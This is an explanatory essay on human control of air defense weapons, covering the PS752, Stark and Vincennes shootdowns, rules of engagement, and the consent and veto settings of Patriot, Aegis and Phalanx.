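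Both accounts have limits. Iran had access to the people and records involved but also had reason to blame one operator, and its final report in 2021 excluded the military's wider conduct. Ukraine rejected that report as a "cynical attempt" to hide the truth, according to the BBC's *Ukraine rejects Iran's final report on downing of flight PS752*. The Canadian team had classified intelligence but no access to the crash site or the crew, and Canada, which had lost 55 citizens, was seeking reparations. The accounts nevertheless agree that the operator probably mistook the airliner for an attacker, and the Canadians found nothing to contradict Iran's statement that he fired without approval.

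At about 02:00 Tehran time, Iran had fired ballistic missiles at two bases in Iraq that housed American troops. Expecting retaliation, it put its air defenses on their highest alert, which in American terms was a change of alert state, and moved mobile launchers near the capital. No American missiles came, but crews received warnings of them. Brigadier General Amir Ali Hajizadeh, who commanded the aerospace force of the Revolutionary Guards, said that the air defense network detected incoming cruise missiles several times, that all units were told to be vigilant, and that crews' "fingers were hovering over buttons to fire".

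One of the launchers was a Russian-made Tor-M1, a short-range vehicle with its own radar and a crew of three or four. According to Iran, the crew failed to realign the system to north after moving the vehicle, so every direction on its display was off by 105 degrees (Iran first reported 107). Flight 752 was to the southeast, where airliners were normal, and was flying northwest from the airport. The operator's screen showed it to the southwest, where Iran expected an attack to come from, and heading northeast toward Tehran, as a cruise missile from Iraq might be.

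The misalignment also made both the track's position and its course look threatening. Because both errors had the same cause, the course was not independent evidence of a threat. The Canadian team's missile experts said the misalignment should not have affected the aircraft's apparent speed or whether it seemed to be climbing. Those readings could have suggested that the aircraft was not a cruise missile, although the experts did not know how precisely this launcher showed altitude. The airliner's transponder was working, but the launcher may have had no way to query it, since Russian military equipment can use a different radio band from civilian transponders.

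Iran's investigators reconstructed the engagement to within about three seconds.

| Tehran time | Event |
|---|---|
| 06:13:56 | The operator detects the aircraft |
| 06:14:21 | He tries to report it to the Coordination Center, but the message does not get through |
| 06:14:41 | Having received no reply, he fires |
| 06:14:59 | The first missile's fuse activates near the aircraft |
| 06:15:11 | He fires again at the same track |
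| 06:18:23 | The aircraft crashes |

Hajizadeh said the operator had 10 seconds to decide. But on Iran's own timeline, the operator had 45 seconds between detection and launch, and spent 20 of them waiting for an answer. The Canadian experts also thought he could probably have stopped a missile in flight by cutting off its radar guidance. That would have given him another 18 seconds to reverse his decision, but no one else is known to have been in a position to stop the missile.

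The Canadian team could not confirm that he ever tried to call. If the link did fail, the team thought overload was a more likely cause than jamming, because the heightened alert had filled the network or given the command post more reports than it could handle. In that case, the alert would have weakened the approval process when crews most needed it, even though the rules for approval had not changed.

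Iran and the Canadians disagree about how long the crew had to notice the misalignment. Iran's final report said that the launcher moved at 04:54 and then stayed on standby, probably with its radar off, until 06:07. That would have given the crew about seven minutes of radar picture before the airliner appeared. The Canadians doubted that a launcher would be on standby during the highest alert. They thought it had probably been operating for six hours, during which nine other flights left the airport. If so, its commanders had repeated chances to notice that departing airliners seemed to be arriving from Iraq.

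Several safeguards were formally in force that morning.

| Safeguard | What happened |
|---|---|
| From about 04:00, airliners could start their engines only after the air defense network had detected and cleared them | Iran says that the military cleared flight 752; nothing shows that the launcher's crew knew |
| The crew had to align the system to north | It failed to do so, according to Iran |
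| The operator had to check targets with the Coordination Center | The center received no message |
| An operator without contact and a fire command could not fire | He fired |

The raised alert had added the first of these steps. Until 04:00, civilian controllers had cleared departures on their own and passed the flight details to the military. The new step let a military officer keep an airliner on the ground, but it could prevent a missile launch only if the flight information reached the people at the launcher.

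Iran also kept Tehran's airspace open and sent airlines no warning before the flight left. Its military had rated the risk of misidentifying an airliner as "low" for flights leaving Tehran but high on four air routes in the west of the country, which controllers stopped using at about 05:15. Closing the airport would have protected the passengers regardless of what the operator believed.

The strictest safeguard was the ban on firing without contact. Under the Iranian rule, an operator who could not reach headquarters was not allowed to fire. Under American doctrine, a total loss of contact changes the mode of control, and the unit's commander takes over responsibility for firing. The Canadian team thought that Iran had probably delegated authority to fire to a lower level than usual that night, but very probably not to the operator. The rules therefore kept the human check in place even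 at the highest alert. But the launcher could evidently fire without any signal from the Coordination Center, so the check depended on the operator holding fire while he believed that a cruise missile was heading for Tehran.

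## Rules of engagement and who may authorize fire

The Iranian ban on firing without contact was a rule of engagement. The United States has one worldwide set of such rules, the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Standing Rules of Engagement/Standing Rules for the Use of Force* (2005), and adds to it for each operation. Much of the document is secret, but *Rules of Engagement* (2020), a chapter of a handbook for American military lawyers, explains its general principles, which are public. The 2005 edition was still current when that chapter appeared.

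The standing rules distinguish force used in self-defense from force used to carry out a mission. Higher authorities can restrict the use of force for a mission for political, military or legal reasons, but they cannot restrict a unit's self-defense.

### Self-defense

A unit may defend itself against a hostile act, which is an attack or other use of force, or against demonstrated hostile intent, which is the threat of imminent force. An aircraft that has dropped a bomb has committed a hostile act. Before that, an air defense crew has to infer intent from signs such as course, speed and radio silence. "Imminent" does not necessarily mean immediate, and people at any level may judge from the facts they have whether an attack is imminent. They should try to calm the situation if time permits, but the rules do not require it.

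The American definition of self-defense always includes other American forces nearby. It includes foreign forces or foreign civilians only if the President or the Secretary of Defense has authorized their defense. A battery guarding an allied city therefore needs that authorization, or mission rules that allow it to fire, before it can engage a bomber that threatens only the city. A unit commander may limit self-defense by individuals in the unit, so a launcher operator may not be able to cite self-defense as a reason to disobey an order to wait.

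Once the proper authority declares an opposing force hostile, American units no longer need to observe a hostile act or hostile intent before attacking. They may attack members of that force because they belong to it, whatever those members are doing, unless they are surrendering or are out of the fight through wounds or sickness. An air defense crew must still establish that an aircraft belongs to the declared force, but it does not have to judge the pilot's intentions. Misidentifying an aircraft becomes more dangerous, because harmless behavior no longer protects the pilot.

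### A menu of permissions

Commanders adapt the standing rules to a mission through supplemental measures. Some are reserved for the President, the Secretary of Defense or a combatant commander, who typically runs American operations in a whole region. These generally permit a weapon or tactic that is otherwise restricted. Measures delegated to lower commanders only add restrictions, so those commanders can tighten the mission rules themselves but must ask to loosen them. By contrast, they can raise an air defense warning themselves but not lower it.

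For coalitions, the *Sanremo Handbook on Rules of Engagement* (Cole, Drew and colleagues, 2009) lists rules in numbered series that any country can use. Series 31 covers the identification of targets, series 60 covers warnings, series 63 covers sensors and illumination, and series 102 covers air-to-air engagements. A commander asks for particular rules in a request message, a higher authority replies with an authorization message, and an implementation message puts the rules into effect. A force might be allowed to point a fire control radar at an approaching aircraft but not to shoot at it except in self-defense. NATO has its own catalog, MC 362/1, and its governing council approves rules for each operation.

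The Sanremo menu deliberately includes contradictory options, because each government approves the rules for its own forces. Cole and colleagues consider it critical that coalition members tell the coalition's commander what their rules are, though they do not think members have to agree on every rule. Some countries treat rules of engagement as orders and others as guidance, and some do not use them to govern self-defense. Two neighboring batteries from different countries could therefore both be at weapons tight and still react differently to the same diving aircraft.

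The six categories of the U.S. Army's air defense rules, which include weapons control status, are also separate items.

| Category | What it settles | If the unit loses all contact with headquarters |
|---|---|---|
| Right of self-defense | When a unit may protect itself | Unchanged |
| Identification criteria | What makes a track friendly, neutral or hostile | The last version received applies |
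| Fire control orders | What to do about one particular track | Headquarters can no longer send any |
| Weapons control status | Which tracks the unit may fire on | The last status received applies |
| Levels of control | Which echelon may approve a shot | The unit's commander decides |
| Modes of control | Whether the unit must ask before firing | The mode becomes autonomous |

In this list, the statuses hold, tight and free run from strict to permissive, and the levels of control run from the area air defense commander through regional and sector commanders to a battalion, battery, platoon or team. A commander can set status and level independently, so three statuses and seven levels give 21 combinations for one type of target. Setting them separately for ballistic missiles, drones, airplanes and helicopters gives 21⁴, or 194,481, combinations, not counting modes of control.

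Nobody would order most combinations of weapons control status and firing authority, and even the sensible ones cannot be ranked in tiers. Suppose one battery is at weapons free but needs a sector commander's approval for each shot, while another is at weapons tight and can approve its own. The first battery has more permitted targets but also more people who can stop a mistake. Ranking one battery above the other would hide this difference, which matters to a pilot flying past.

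### Who approves, and whether the unit has to ask

The joint force commander holds the authority to approve a shot and can delegate it down the chain of command. Control at a high level helps only if information reaches the person deciding, so the Army stations a fire control officer and a small team beside whoever holds the authority. The Army considers it essential that the team can see the shared air picture and reach the batteries by voice and data link.

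Authority to fire at drones and rockets is usually held low in the chain of command because getting approval takes time. In a hypothetical example, a crew detects a drone 3 kilometers away, approaching at 30 meters per second, and must hit it before it comes within 1 kilometer. The crew has about 67 seconds. If identifying and aiming take 30, it has 37 left, but getting approval through three headquarters at 15 seconds each would take 45. If a rocket is 15 seconds from impact, the crew has no time to request approval.

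Delegating authority to the crew solves the timing problem but takes the decision away from people who might have known that the drone was friendly. The Army tries to compensate with early warning and an airspace plan that reduces the risk to friendly aircraft. Planners then have to provide much of the protection before the engagement begins, because there is little time for checking once it starts.

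The Army uses centralized control, in which the unit must ask headquarters for permission to fire, to reduce the chance of shooting at friendly aircraft. It uses decentralized control to increase the chance of engaging an enemy as soon as it comes within range. Under decentralized control, headquarters steps in only to protect a friendly aircraft, assign a target or stop two batteries from shooting at the same target.

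The difference depends on how busy headquarters is. In another invented example, batteries want to engage 30 tracks in ten minutes, 3 of which are friendly. An officer at headquarters needs 20 seconds to check each track and never makes a mistake. The officer can check all 30 in time, so in both modes the batteries engage 27 enemies and no friends. If the number of tracks doubles to 60, including 6 friends, the officer can still check only 30.

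| Mode, with 60 tracks | Enemies engaged | Friends engaged | Enemies not engaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centralized | 27 | 0 | 27 |
| Decentralized | 54 | 3 | 0 |

The choice between centralized and decentralized control matters only for tracks that nobody at headquarters has time to check. A commander who moves to decentralized control on a quiet night may notice no change until the first large attack, when units could fire on the wrong aircraft before headquarters can stop them.

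### Autonomous operations

Autonomous operations begin when a firing unit has lost all voice, data link and text chat communication with higher headquarters. The Army lists this as a third mode of control and refers to the mode "selected", but no commander selects this one. A broken antenna or enemy jamming can cause it.

Here, "autonomous" describes a crewed unit operating without a headquarters. The unit's commander takes full responsibility for firing under the existing rules, the last weapons control status and any earlier directives.

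The transition removes both the person who had to approve a shot under centralized control and the person who could have stopped one under decentralized control. The unit also stops receiving changes to its other settings, so if headquarters changes the status from free to tight one minute after the link fails, the isolated unit remains at free. Jamming and overload are more likely during an attack, so a unit may lose contact with headquarters when aircraft are hardest to identify.

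A unit's position is less clear when only some of its communications fail. A battery that has lost its data link but still has a radio is not autonomous under the definition. If it was under centralized control, it must still ask permission to fire, and must describe the track by radio to someone who may not be able to see it. The Patriot battery that shot down the British Tornado in 2003 had limited contact with the wider network.

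### The USS Stark

In two events less than 14 months apart, crews in the Persian Gulf made opposite errors in judging hostile intent. Iran and Iraq were at war and attacking merchant ships, and American warships patrolled the same waters.

On 17 May 1987 an Iraqi fighter hit the frigate USS Stark with two missiles, killing 37 sailors. Rear Admiral Grant Sharp led the main investigation, and the U.S. Navy (2018) gave a records requester a copy of his report with the opinions deleted. A congressional committee also investigated, but the U.S. Naval Institute, a professional association, considers the Navy's report more authoritative because its investigators cross-examined all the participants, while the committee interviewed only enlisted sailors.

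The rules already allowed the Stark to fire first. They gave its captain the right and the responsibility to defend the ship against an imminent attack, and included the sentence "We do not want, nor intend, to absorb a first attack." They also set out graduated steps, beginning with asking an unknown aircraft to identify itself. Briefers had told the captain that a deliberate attack on an American warship was unlikely but an indiscriminate one was a significant danger.

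| Local time | Event |
|---|---|
| 20:15 | The captain learns of an Iraqi aircraft flying south and tells the officer running the combat center to watch it closely |
| 21:01 | The Stark's own radar detects the fighter |
| 21:03 | With the fighter 43 nautical miles away, an operator asks to send the standard warning; the officer answers, "No, wait" |
| 21:05 | The fighter turns toward the ship, and nobody in the combat center notices |
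| 21:07 | The fighter launches its first missile; the officer notices the turn and sends for the captain |
| 21:08 | The ship makes its first radio call to the fighter, which launches a second missile |
| 21:09 | Both missiles hit |

The Stark never fired a weapon, but its crew had not weighed the evidence and decided to hold fire. The officer in charge expected the fighter to fly past and gave little thought to an attack until it was under way. The weapons control position was vacant, the technician assigned to the fire control radar had left the room, and the gun meant to shoot down incoming missiles was on standby. The captain believed the ship was in readiness condition "III yellow", while members of the watch believed it was in "III white". The crew did not understand that the aircraft was a threat, and more permissive rules would not have changed that.

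The Iraqi pilot was following a very permissive rule. According to a Pentagon account reported by the Los Angeles Times (1987), Iraq regarded any ship inside a zone that Iran had closed to foreign shipping as hostile, and the pilot was sure his target was inside it. The Pentagon put the Stark 10 to 15 nautical miles outside the zone, and the U.S. Navy put it 20 miles outside. By either estimate, the rule failed because it identified targets by location and the pilot was wrong about where the ship was.

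The United States then revised its rules. In his review of the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote that the revision clarified commanders' authority to act on hostile intent and emphasized that they did not have to be shot at first. The old rules had already given them that authority. The government deleted the text of the new rules from the published investigation, so outsiders cannot tell whether the revision widened the authority or only changed the emphasis.

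In September 1987, the United States gave pilots some of the burden of avoiding an attack by issuing a notice that told them to monitor distress frequencies over the Gulf. The notice warned that failing to answer, or flying in a threatening way, could expose their aircraft to U.S. defensive measures.

### The USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air flight 655, an Airbus on a scheduled trip to Dubai, killing all 290 people aboard. The cruiser was fighting Iranian gunboats, one of which had fired at the cruiser's helicopter. The airliner had taken off 27 minutes late from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's air force also used, and was on a course toward the ship.

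| Time (GMT) | Event |
|---|---|
| 06:47 | The ship's radar detects the aircraft at 47 nautical miles, and a crew member labels it "unknown, assumed enemy" |
| 06:49 | The ship begins radio warnings |
| 06:50 | An operator reports an IFF code associated with Iranian F-14 fighters |
| 06:51 | The captain tells headquarters that he will fire at 20 miles unless the aircraft turns away; headquarters agrees but tells him to warn it first. An officer calls out that it might be a commercial aircraft |
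| 06:52 | The aircraft passes the 20-mile point, and the captain waits |
| 06:53 | Crew members report that the aircraft is descending |
| 06:54 | The captain fires two missiles, which hit the airliner 8 miles from the ship |

The ship's recorded data show that the airliner transmitted a civilian code throughout and never descended before the missiles hit. The operator who reported the F-14 code had probably picked up a military aircraft on the ground, because he had left his IFF equipment aimed at the area around Bandar Abbas while the airliner flew on. The investigators could not fully explain the reports of descent, but they thought stress might have led the crew to fit new information to its belief that a fighter was attacking.

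Radio silence seemed to confirm that belief. But the airliner's pilot was probably too busy climbing to monitor the civilian distress frequency, and the warnings did not make clear which aircraft they were meant for. Obeying such a call could also be dangerous. Less than four weeks earlier, a British Airways flight had turned on instructions from another American ship and nearly collided with another civilian aircraft.

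The captain, Will Rogers, consulted a higher commander, Rear Admiral Anthony Less, who led the American task force from a ship in Bahrain. Less agreed that Rogers could engage the aircraft. But Less had no usable real-time data link, and his staff had not plotted the airline routes and schedules in the command center, so he had no independent evidence for an objection. His approval was a formality, and the only human check he provided was the instruction to warn the aircraft.

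### How much the new rules explain

The U.S. Department of Defense concluded that Rogers had applied the rules correctly given the information he had. The department was judging its own forces, and Iran had not supplied the evidence it held, but the older rules, from 1987, support that conclusion. They allowed defense against an imminent attack, so a captain who believed a fighter was descending toward his ship could have fired under them too.

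The revision may still have made captains more willing to use authority they already had. The investigators named the Stark among 16 main reasons for Rogers's decision and also mentioned the memory of it as one of the human pressures on him. No one can separate the effect of the new wording from that of the 37 deaths on the Stark, because any captain in the Gulf would have known about both.

Other evidence suggests that the revision did not make captains fire automatically. Rogers held fire at 20 miles, against his air warfare officer's recommendation, because the ship had detected no radar emissions from the aircraft. The frigate USS Sides, in the same task force and about 18 miles from the Vincennes, was tracking the same aircraft. Its captain judged the aircraft harmless, and some of his crew thought it was an airliner. The comparison is imperfect because the aircraft was flying toward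 the Vincennes and would not pass as close to the Sides, but it does show that a trained crew could reach a different conclusion from the same track.

The crews' expectations may have mattered more than the rules. In the month before the shootdown, American ships in the Gulf issued 150 challenges, 125 of them to Iranian military aircraft and 2 to airliners. A crew relying on that record would expect any aircraft it challenged to be military. At least 1,775 commercial flights passed through the airspace handled by controllers in Oman in one week that July, but ships seldom challenged airliners because most flew high and were easy to recognize. Neither number can be used to estimate the odds that a low aircraft leaving Bandar Abbas was military. Airlines had scheduled ten departures from there that day.

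The senior officers who reviewed the case disagreed about how much the crew's mistakes mattered. General George Crist, who headed U.S. Central Command, thought that the last report of a rapid descent "may have been pivotal", in which case a glance at the altitude reading might have saved the airliner. Crowe doubted that any of the false reports had been decisive. Without the F-14 report, he argued, the aircraft would have remained "unidentified assumed hostile", and the crew would probably have done the same thing. If he was right, correcting the crew's errors would not have been enough, because the crew assumed the aircraft was hostile until shown otherwise, and its pilots did not know they were under suspicion.

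The investigators recommended no change to the rules of engagement, but they proposed telling Iran that American forces would consider aircraft crossing the Gulf to or from Iran nonthreatening only above 25,000 feet, with an exception for small aircraft and helicopters that announced themselves by radio. Under the Army's present list of six categories, the proposal would count as a change to the rules because it would alter the identification criteria. Crist rejected it, preferring to handle the matter through the international civil aviation authorities.

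## Automatic, semi-automatic and manual engagement modes

On the Vincennes, the captain decided to fire and his crew launched the missiles. Crews can also set the engagement mode on a ship of that type so that it launches without waiting for such a decision. In semi-automatic mode, the system prepares a shot but fires only if a person orders it, while in automatic mode it fires unless a person stops it.

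*The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) distinguishes consent, where the engagement proceeds only if the person authorizes it, from veto, where it proceeds as long as the person remains passive. Engineers also call these having a human "in the loop" and "on the loop", respectively. *Humanwashing* (2026) cites a 1991 work on aircraft automation by Billings, in which "management by consent" requires the pilot to be involved and therefore have some awareness of what is happening. A veto does not require this awareness, since an operator can leave it unused without having looked at the screen.

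The difference between requiring consent and allowing a veto matters most when the operator is distracted or undecided, because the system then fires unless it needs consent. The same is true of decentralized and centralized control, but under decentralized control a crew normally still has to fire the weapon, whereas in automatic mode the system fires without anyone acting.

### Patriot

The Department of the Army's *Operations and Training Patriot* (1987) gives a detailed public account of Patriot's controls. It describes the system as the Army first used it, against aircraft, and later software may behave differently. During a battle, the only crewed station in a battery is a truck-mounted shelter with two operator consoles. One operator starts and monitors engagements, and the other makes sure the battery does not engage friendly aircraft. They select automatic or semi-automatic mode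 at the console, following the unit's standing procedures.

In both modes the computer ranks the most threatening targets in a queue and reassesses them every second. In semi-automatic mode an operator must press an "engage" switch for each one. If the order comes from battalion headquarters, an operator there presses a switch that alerts the battery, and the battery's operator then presses another. In automatic mode the computer works through the queue by itself. The operators mainly monitor it, but can still add targets by hand. John Hawley, a psychologist and former air defense officer who began working on Patriot in the late 1970s, wrote for the Washington think tank CNAS (2017) that semi-automatic mode was only slightly more automated than the older Hawk system, while automatic mode was a significant jump.

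In a third arrangement, an operator at battalion headquarters can mark a target "process for engagement", after which the computer chooses the battery and the timing and sends the order without further action by the operator. The operator approves the target but not when it is engaged, and the track may change course after that approval.

In automatic mode, weapons hold, tight and free are also instructions to the computer. The crew sets the status with three switches, and if nobody presses one, the system stays at tight. The computer never fires by itself at a track labeled friendly or at anything in a weapons hold area. An officer at battalion headquarters, many kilometers away, can change a battery's status over the data link. The battery's computer applies the change automatically, so the officer can widen what the battery fires at without anyone in the battery touching a control.

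Patriot has a separate setting for identification, which operators can do by hand or leave to the software. The software gives each track positive or negative points for its location, speed, IFF response and jamming, and assigns a label from the total. It has three sets of point values, for peacetime, increased alert and wartime, so switching sets can change the labels of many tracks at once. The identification setting and the weapons control status together show how much a person must do before an automatic launch.

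| Status, with the engagement mode on automatic | Operators label tracks | Software labels tracks |
|---|---|---|
| Hold | No automatic fire | No automatic fire |
| Tight | May fire once someone labels a track hostile | May fire at tracks that the software labels hostile |
| Free | May fire at any track that nobody has labeled friendly | May fire at tracks that the software labels hostile or unknown |

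The system always labels a track friendly if it gives a valid encrypted IFF reply. Every other track begins as "unknown". Under weapons tight, an unknown track is not a permitted target until someone labels it hostile, so hand labeling works as consent. Under weapons free, an unknown track is a permitted target until someone labels it friendly, so hand labeling works as a veto. The 1987 system had no "neutral" label, so an operator who recognized an airliner in a weapons free area had to give it some form of "friend" label to protect it from automatic fire.

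The crew can give itself time to object to an automatic launch by setting an "operator override time" of 0 to 30 seconds, which keeps a target on the queue for at least that long before launch. The display shows the seconds remaining and puts a dash beside any target that the computer is holding only for the operator's review. But the battery's display does not re-sort automatically when the queue order changes. A track number blinks, and the operator must press a switch to see the new order, so an operator who misses the blinking may be studying the wrong aircraft.

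Before launch, an operator can stop an automatic engagement by labeling the track friendly or changing the weapons control status. The system also sends a last IFF query and cancels the shot if it receives a valid encrypted reply, but it skips this step if the IFF equipment is not working. After launch, the crew can shut off the radar, which destroys every missile the battery has in flight, including those aimed at real attackers, and erases the battery's tracks. An operator would therefore need to be very sure the engagement was a mistake.

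In 1987 the Department of the Army preferred automatic mode because it expected future battles to be intense. Outsiders may struggle to establish which mode a crew used. For example, *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) states that operators kept the final decision in the 2003 Patriot shootdowns, but Bertuccelli's *Patriot Missile Supervisory Control Study* (2004) reports a belief that the system was in automatic mode.

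### Aegis

Aegis, the Navy's combat system for cruisers and destroyers, can also carry an engagement from detection to launch without human action. Crews write if-then rules, called "doctrine statements", to set which tracks it may engage this way. *Trust in the Machine* (Montgomery, 2019), a Naval War College paper by a serving commander, lists what the rules can refer to: a track's position, course, speed, identity and IFF response, and whether it is in the air, on the surface or underwater.

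A hypothetical statement might read, "Engage any airborne track that is within 30 kilometers, below 100 meters, approaching at more than 250 meters per second and not answering IFF." This would cover a sea-skimming missile and exclude an airliner at cruising height, but it would also cover a friendly fighter returning low and fast with a broken transponder. The rule's author can prevent that mistake only by anticipating it.

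Crews prepare these statements before a deployment, using what they know about threats in the region, and should revise them when the ship moves elsewhere. The person writing a rule may have weeks but no aircraft to examine, while the operator who later sees the aircraft may have only seconds. *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities*, by former U.S. deputy secretary of defense Work (2021), describes the same reversal in general terms. It notes that a person chooses the target before activating a semi-autonomous weapon, whereas an autonomous weapon selects the target after a person activates it.

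Aegis has four grades of automation.

| Grade | What the system does | What a person must do |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Tracks objects and displays them | Direct each engagement |
| Semi-Auto | Also prepares a firing solution for tracks that fit a statement | Decide to fire |
| Auto SM | Carries out more of the preparation | Still act before launch |
| Auto-Special | Fires at tracks that fit a statement | Nothing, but may intervene |

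The names can mislead, because a ship in "Auto SM" still needs a person's consent to launch. Only Auto-Special lets the ship fire without consent unless the crew vetoes the launch. The grade can differ from one statement to another, so a captain can reserve automatic fire for incoming missiles that leave no time for a decision and require consent for everything else.

The crew also has a physical control separate from the software, the Fire Inhibit Switch, which they operate with a key to enable or disable the ship's vertical missile launchers. When it is off, no doctrine statement can launch a missile from them, even if a track meets the statement's criteria. It works like the Navy's weapon postures, which kept firing devices in a safe, but the crew can reverse it much faster.

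In practice, according to Montgomery, the Navy uses both the statements and the key to require a human decision between detection and launch. The officers Montgomery interviewed gave two reasons. They regarded a decision to use lethal force as the commanding officer's responsibility, and they did not trust the system enough. Some of that distrust came from the radar, which can show false contacts or miss real ones in turbulent air or near a coast. The rest came from uncertainty about how the statements interact. For example, if one statement covers low, fast tracks and another covers an air corridor, the operator has to know what the system will do with a low, fast track inside the corridor.

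Montgomery thinks this caution is becoming dangerous as supersonic missiles spread, and uses the Vincennes to argue that people can be the weaker part of the system. The ship's computer had the correct IFF code and altitude while the crew believed otherwise. But correct data would not necessarily have saved the airliner from automatic fire. A statement that required a rapid descent would have spared it, whereas one that covered any approaching track labeled "assumed enemy" would have killed the passengers sooner, because a crew member had applied that label when the airliner was first detected.

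### Phalanx and similar guns

Phalanx is a rapid-fire gun with its own radar, and is a ship's last defense against missiles that get past its other defenses. ARI (Americans for Responsible Innovation), a policy group, lists it with Aegis and Patriot among weapons that can select and engage targets "under defined conditions" without a person triggering each shot. Once the crew switches the gun to automatic, its computer fires at objects whose speed and course fall within set limits. The crew can order it to hold fire or switch it out of automatic.

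Operators of these guns have little time to consent to an engagement or veto it. Suppose a gun can start hitting a missile 2 kilometers away and must destroy it before it comes within 500 meters. A missile flying at 300 meters per second covers that 1.5 kilometers in 5 seconds. An operator who waits to see what the gun is shooting at will usually be too late to change the result.

The crew's main decision is therefore when to switch the gun on. The Stark's gun was on standby and did not fire when two missiles hit the ship. But a gun left on automatic all the time could fire on a friendly aircraft that flies like a missile, because the limits on speed and course do not identify whose aircraft it is. The crew can prevent this by switching the gun off before the aircraft arrives, if someone knows it is coming.

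### When a veto is real

Whether a person has time to intervene is partly a matter of arithmetic. In another invented example, a radar detects a missile 25 kilometers away, and the defenders must intercept it before it comes within 5 kilometers. Forming a track takes 10 seconds and the interceptor's flight takes 8. The time left for a person, in seconds, is

(25,000 − 5,000) ÷ speed − 10 − 8

with the speed in meters per second.

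| Missile's speed | Time to cover 20 km | Time left for a person |
|---|---|---|
| 300 m/s | 67 s | 49 s |
| 500 m/s | 40 s | 22 s |
| 700 m/s | 29 s | 10.6 s |
| 850 m/s | 23.5 s | 5.5 s |
| 1,000 m/s | 20 s | 2 s |

The time left for a person to act shrinks faster than the missile's speed grows, because forming the track and flying the interceptor always take 18 seconds. From 300 to 850 meters per second, the speed rises by a factor of less than 3 while the person's time falls by a factor of 9. Above about 1,100 meters per second, no time is left, and even an automatic system would fire too late.

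Small changes in other conditions can leave no time for a human check. If a hill hides the missile until it is 20 kilometers away, defenders still have 32 seconds against the slower missile but are already about a third of a second too late against the faster one. Without the hill, asking three headquarters for permission, as in the earlier drone example, would use 45 of the 49 seconds available against the slower missile.

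These figures are the most time a person could have, and the person gets it only if the system waits. A system in automatic mode may fire as soon as it has a track, which leaves no time for a veto before launch even when 49 seconds were available. Firing early is useful because it may leave time for a second shot if the first one misses. With Patriot's override time set to 20 seconds, the operator facing the slower missile would have that long to object, and the system would still launch 29 seconds before the last useful moment.

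A 20-second pause would exceed the 5.5 seconds available against the faster missile. The Department of the Army lists both the override time and the need to protect the threatened site among the factors that determine when to launch, but does not rank them. A crew needs to know which takes priority, because waiting out the full pause lets the missile through, and launching in time to protect the site removes most of the operator's promised review.

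An operator can have longer to veto an engagement than to consent to one, because a veto can still take effect after launch. In the example, if the system fires at the last possible moment and the crew can destroy the interceptor in flight, the operator facing the faster missile has 13.5 seconds to veto instead of 5.5. On a Patriot battery of the 1987 type, however, a veto after launch could mean shutting down the radar during an attack.

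### What people can do in the time

The calculation depends on how long a person takes, and the evidence on that is rough. Citing a laboratory study of automated driving by Lu, Coster and de Winter, ARI reports that people need at least about 3 seconds to build even minimal awareness of a situation, and that their understanding keeps improving until about 7 seconds. By that standard, the 5.5 seconds in the example allow a poorly informed decision. An air defense operator may well need longer than a driver, who can see the road, because the operator must judge an aircraft from a symbol and a few numbers.

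Bertuccelli, in a student case study at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, estimated that a Patriot officer needs 10 to 60 seconds to verify a launch, check the predicted impact point and identify the target. An officer who needs even 10 seconds cannot make a considered decision about the 850-meter-per-second missile, and one who needs 60 would exceed the 49 seconds available against the slower missile. The same study put the flight times of two Iraqi ballistic missiles at 3 to 4 minutes and 6 to 7 minutes. Detection, identification and launch preparation would take a total of 50 to 100 seconds, so semi-automatic operation could be feasible even against some ballistic missiles if the radar detects them early in flight.

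ARI wants Congress to require at least 5 seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon uses lethal force. The proposal would exempt defensive systems that must respond without delay, and would let commanders waive the rule if they notified Congress. The missile at 850 meters per second would leave the operator half a second more than the minimum, but little chance of understanding what was happening. ARI says the delay is necessary for meaningful oversight but does not guarantee it.

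Combat experience supports that caution. The captain of the Vincennes had about 3 minutes and 40 seconds between learning that the aircraft might be a threat and deciding to fire, and the operator who shot down flight 752 had 45 seconds between detection and launch. Both had more time than the driving study suggests a person needs, but both misread the situation and fired. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (2020) adds that an operator with a veto needs guidance on when a veto is justified. Without it, an operator who doubts a track could spend the available seconds wondering whether doubt is enough to justify a veto.

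Watching a machine for long periods is also difficult, especially when the machine is reliable. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) cites a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera on automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. People made significantly more such errors when the automation was constantly accurate than when its accuracy varied. An operator who has seen the system get everything right for months may be badly prepared for its first mistake.

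A more accurate system can be safer even if its operators catch a smaller share of its errors. Suppose that one system mislabels 50 of every 1,000 tracks and its operators catch 80 percent of the errors, which leaves 10. A second system mislabels only 10, but its operators trust it more and catch 30 percent, which leaves 7. The second system is slightly safer overall, even though its operators' veto is much weaker. A commander who judged it only by its low error rate might still overestimate how much the operators add.

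### Newer weapons

The U.S. Army is fielding a fire control network called IBCS (Integrated Battle Command System), which links radars and launchers that used to work only within their own batteries. With it, a crew can fire at a target that a distant radar has found. If such a radar detects the example's 850-meter-per-second missile at 60 kilometers instead of 25, the time left for a person rises from 5.5 seconds to about 47, nearly as much as a lone battery has against the slower missile. Networking can therefore restore a human check that speed had removed, if commanders give the extra time to a person and do not use it all for additional shots. The network can also spread one radar's mistake to every connected launcher.

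A slow attack drone flying at 50 meters per second, again an invented figure, would take 400 seconds to cover the 20 kilometers, leaving an operator more than six minutes to respond. But if 40 drones arrive together, one operator has at most 10 seconds for each. Work says Patriot and Aegis have automatic modes because of large raids, and notes that both can return quickly to human control, which matters most when friendly aircraft are nearby. For drones, the case for automation depends on how many arrive at once, so adding operators could do some of what automatic fire does.

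Both sides in the war in Ukraine have used small drones that keep flying toward a target the pilot has chosen even after jamming cuts the radio link. This capability is useful because jamming could otherwise stop the attack. Once the link is cut, the pilot has consented to the target but can no longer veto the attack. If the link fails 2 kilometers from the target and the drone flies at 30 meters per second, the pilot cannot stop the attack to spare someone who walks into the drone's path during the remaining 67 seconds or so.

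A weapon that searches for its own target takes automation further, because nobody has approved the particular target. In the years after the 1991 Gulf War, the United States developed and successfully tested one, the Low-Cost Autonomous Attack System (LOCAAS), which was meant to search 62 square miles for missile launchers. According to Work, the Pentagon never fielded it because its leaders thought the risk of hitting the wrong target was too high. A data link could have let an operator intervene, but it would have added cost and given an enemy something to attack.

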